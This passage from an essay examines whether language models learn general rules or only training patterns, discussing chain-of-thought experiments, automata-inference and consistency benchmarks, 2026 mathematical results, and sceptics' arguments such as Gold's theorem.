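|---|---|---|---|
| RR | RR | 100% | 100% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
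| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model had practised both operations but never R twice. It carried out the first R correctly and then followed the most similar chain from training, which ended with S. For ABCD, it would write NOPQ and then QNOP, although a second R gives ABCD. R and S give the same result in either order, so in the last row the model could write the steps of the familiar chain and still reach the right answer to the new one.

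Zhao and colleagues also trained a model only on four-letter strings, and it got no three-letter or five-letter strings right. Small changes in the problems' wording also reduced accuracy, mainly when they affected the letters or the names of the operations. The researchers called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage". They concluded that it copies patterns from training and that the same principles apply to large pretrained models.

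The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because nothing in the training data favoured the intended rule over alternatives. In the second row, every training chain that contained R also contained S, so the data fit both the intended rule, "do what the second symbol says", and the rule "after R, always do S". The length test had the same problem, because a model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that length can vary. Zhou and colleagues had already found that transformers trained on a single length do not generalise to others. The experiment also had very low task diversity, with two operations and three chains, and low diversity often prevents generalisation even when transformers can learn the general rule.

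Further training on as little as 0.015% of the missing data quickly taught the model the new chain. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, since it has to be repeated for every new case. But if a full dataset contains all 456,976 four-letter strings, 0.015% of it is about 70 examples. A model that can learn a chain from about 70 strings and apply it to the rest has probably already learned something reusable about the operations.

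The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises other objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, arguing that the task is computation, not reasoning, because it offers no choice between approaches and no chance to notice a mistake and backtrack. Goedecke also considers the model far too small and objects that the study calls AI reasoning fake without comparing it with human reasoning, which also often fails outside familiar areas.

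The first objection is a good reason not to apply the result to models that revise their work, though a model that reasons well should still be able to apply the same operation twice. The objection about size is weaker than it looks, because models of different sizes learned a new chain from extra data in much the same way. However, none of those models had more varied data, which is probably a more important difference than size. The comparison with people affects whether "mirage" is the right word, but it doesn't change the failure that the researchers measured.

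The press mostly repeated the broad claim. Slashdot passed on an Ars Technica story under the headline *LLMs' 'Simulated Reasoning' Abilities Are a 'Brittle Mirage,' Researchers Find*, and The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* presented the claim as part of a trend. In the abstract of the conference version, Zhao and colleagues ask the more balanced question of when and why such reasoning "succeeds or fails".

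### Current models and a hidden machine

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing commercial models on hidden rules that a program has just generated. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, did this with deterministic finite automata. Such a machine reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly the strings that contain a "b" by starting in a rejecting state, moving to an accepting state at the first "b" and staying there.

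The model could test whether the hidden machine accepted a particular string, or it could propose a complete machine. If the proposal was wrong, it received a string that one machine accepted and the other rejected. In one run on the example above, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a machine that accepts nothing and got back "bba", which the hidden machine accepts. It then proposed one that accepts everything and got back "aaa". Its third proposal, a machine that accepts all strings with at least one "b", was correct. Two classic algorithms for this problem, L* and TTT, needed six and nine queries.

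The models did much worse on larger machines. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the machine 85% of the time. With eight or nine states, none of the six models succeeded more than 25% of the time, while the classic algorithms always succeeded. When it did succeed on these larger machines, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 46% more queries than TTT. The three models that did not reason before answering never identified a machine with four or more states.

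Menaged and colleagues separated two causes of failure by running standard algorithms on the answers each model had collected. If none of the algorithms could identify the machine, the model's queries had not produced enough information. If at least one could, the model had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion. Every model failed in both ways. As runs grew longer, models also made more queries whose answers could be deduced from earlier answers. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model did so about 20% of the time.

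No model ever produced the same sequence of queries as a classic algorithm, and some runs needed fewer queries. This is evidence that the models did not succeed by reciting textbook methods. The failures reflect poorly on the models, because L* is well known and the training data probably described a reliable general method.

The study shows that the models of early 2026 could discover small hidden rules by experiment but became unreliable as the rules grew, much as small transformers did with longer sums. The results do not set a limit on complete systems, because the models had no tools apart from the two kinds of query. A model that could also run code might write L* as a short program and solve every machine. Newer models have also replaced those tested.

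### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* tests more recent models and measures consistency as well as ability. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

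The strictest score is the chance that a model is right on 16 attempts in a row, four on each question. If c_j of the six answers to question j are correct, the score for the family is

C(c₁,4)/15 × C(c₂,4)/15 × C(c₃,4)/15 × C(c₄,4)/15

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four of all six. With 24 correct answers, the score is 1. A single wrong answer makes one factor 5/15 and reduces the family's score to one third.

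The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the strict score, which is the share of questions a model got right on all 16 attempts. Across all 18 models, the strict score ranged from 19% to 92%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread at random, its strict score would have been about 70%. It was 92.4%, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

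A model that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three correctly. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had the underlying ability. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. Details that should not affect the method can evidently affect whether models apply it correctly.

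Errors in reading images, rather than problems with rules, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped little with those errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Consistent success on text and symbols therefore depended heavily on written reasoning, which many small experiments exclude.

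The scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more consistent than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person answered a question only once, and the researchers did not test them on the variants. The hardest category for people was logical deduction, which models almost always solved.

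### The mathematics of 2026

The same generation of models has solved famous open problems. In 1946, Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, by making two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it grows faster than he thought.

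By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. For F it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u − v², v), reverses F. The conjecture was that a constant, nonzero determinant guarantees such a reverse map. Confirming a counterexample only requires computing its determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Kelly and colleagues also cite AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis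 in the proof checker Lean.

Nobody had found these results before, so no training set contained them. Models are therefore not limited to retrieving stored answers. The kind of generalisation involved is less clear. A network could have learned a function that gives good answers far from its data, as the best regression transformers did on the far side of the sphere. Or it could have tried many combinations of familiar steps and kept one that passed a check.

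The second explanation fits proofs well. The theorem is new, but each step can be a familiar operation, and a mathematician or a program can check every step. However, search and checking cannot fully explain how a model finds a new proof. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. Random search would need about 10³⁰ attempts. A model that picks the right step half the time would need about a billion, and one that is right 90% of the time would need about 24. The model has to make these choices on a problem that nobody has solved, so it must generalise to make them well. The more a model relies on good choices instead of many attempts, the more of its success comes from what it learned.

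In interviews with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described what language models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model assembles fragments that resemble the reasoning in its training data, and in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, the checks provide the signal for selecting good fragments. In one of his experiments, replacing a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal task. Logical-looking steps therefore do not prove that the model used them to reach its answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model in the unit distance proof reasoned as a person would, without Lean to check its steps.

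The public record cannot settle this disagreement. OpenAI released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, not the original text. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Records of all attempts would show how much the model searched. One success in ten thousand runs would suggest selection, while frequent success would suggest a good guide.
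- Runs without external checkers, or with no chance to revise, would show how much of the result depends on them.
- Variants of a solved problem in which the original trick fails would show whether the model can adapt its method.
- A model trained without a particular technique, or a whole branch of mathematics, could show whether it can reinvent what it never read.

The last test would be the most informative and the most expensive, because developers would have to control the pretraining data as carefully as researchers do for small models.

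### Patterns and generators

A sceptic can accept all these successes and still doubt that models learn hidden rules. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus restates an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data. Rohit Krishnan makes a related argument in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, published on Strange Loop Canon. The title refers to ancient astronomers, who predicted the planets' motions well by adding circles to circles but did not discover the law of gravity.

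Krishnan distinguishes patterns from the generators that produce them, and starts with a familiar problem, that many generators fit the same pattern. Krishnan supports this with Gold's theorem. Suppose a learner sees the strings a, aa and aaa. The rule might be "any number of a's" or "at most three a's". If the learner guesses the first and the second is true, no correct example will ever contradict the guess. If it always guesses the smallest set that fits, it will never settle on the unlimited rule. For a rich enough collection of rules, no learner is guaranteed to identify the right one from positive examples alone.

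Krishnan also trained small transformers on combinations of waves and on simple cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change by a fixed local rule, and found that they had trouble learning the underlying rules. The essay also cites the orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues. Developers can correct each failure with more data, but in Krishnan's view the model still doesn't learn the underlying law. People learn to drive with about 50 hours of instruction, while by 2019 Waymo's cars had driven 20 million real miles and 10 billion simulated ones. Written reasoning helps, but a model learns to reason from examples, so the same problem applies to its reasoning.

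*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes a formal claim about rules too complex for circuits of fixed depth. A model no more powerful than these circuits can match such a rule on every case in a benchmark, but it must fail on infinitely many larger cases. More training data extends the range of cases the model gets right but doesn't remove the limit. The paper concludes that no benchmark score is evidence that a model learned the rule.

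That conclusion is too strong. No finite test can prove that a person has learned addition either, but success on many unfamiliar sums makes it more likely. Researchers also have evidence beyond benchmarks, because they can look inside a network and edit it, as they did with the taxi model. The limit applies to a fixed amount of computation, and a model that writes out its steps can do more computation on longer problems.

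Gold's theorem has a similar weakness as an argument about current models. It shows that success can't be guaranteed, but models may still succeed in practice. It also assumes that the learner never finds out what is wrong, whereas failed programs, incorrect proofs and counterexamples from a hidden machine all provide that information. Krishnan's essay accepts that reasoning can supply negative examples, that models learn some underlying principles from enough data, and that what they do is reasoning for most purposes. Krishnan's earlier essay, *What can LLMs never do?*, was more categorical, predicting that even elaborate systems of language models "won't really be able to generalise beyond" their training data.

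A broader reply is that a general method is itself a generating function. The regression transformers, for example, learned a procedure that worked for weight vectors absent from their training data. Similarly, people produce many mathematical texts by trying small cases, looking for counterexamples and checking each step. A model that has learned those methods has learned part of what generated the texts, even if it has not learned the law behind a set of orbits. It could then look for that law by proposing formulas and testing them.

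This reply answers the claim that models learn only surface patterns, but it does not show how general their methods are. The regression procedure failed when inputs used dimensions absent from training, and methods of reasoning may have similar gaps. The automata experiment also suggests limits, since the models' methods of discovery worked on small machines but failed on larger ones. The mathematical results show methods that generalise much further, though in a subject with a large written record and reliable ways to check answers.

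The two views differ most about tasks that do not exist yet. Krishnan expects machines that can do any existing human job but cannot yet adapt to new jobs people invent. If models have learned general methods, they should learn a new job from instructions, attempts and feedback, even when no text about it existed during training. Researchers could test this with newly invented tasks that do not closely resemble any in the training data, provided the tasks are long enough to require a method and have results that can be checked.
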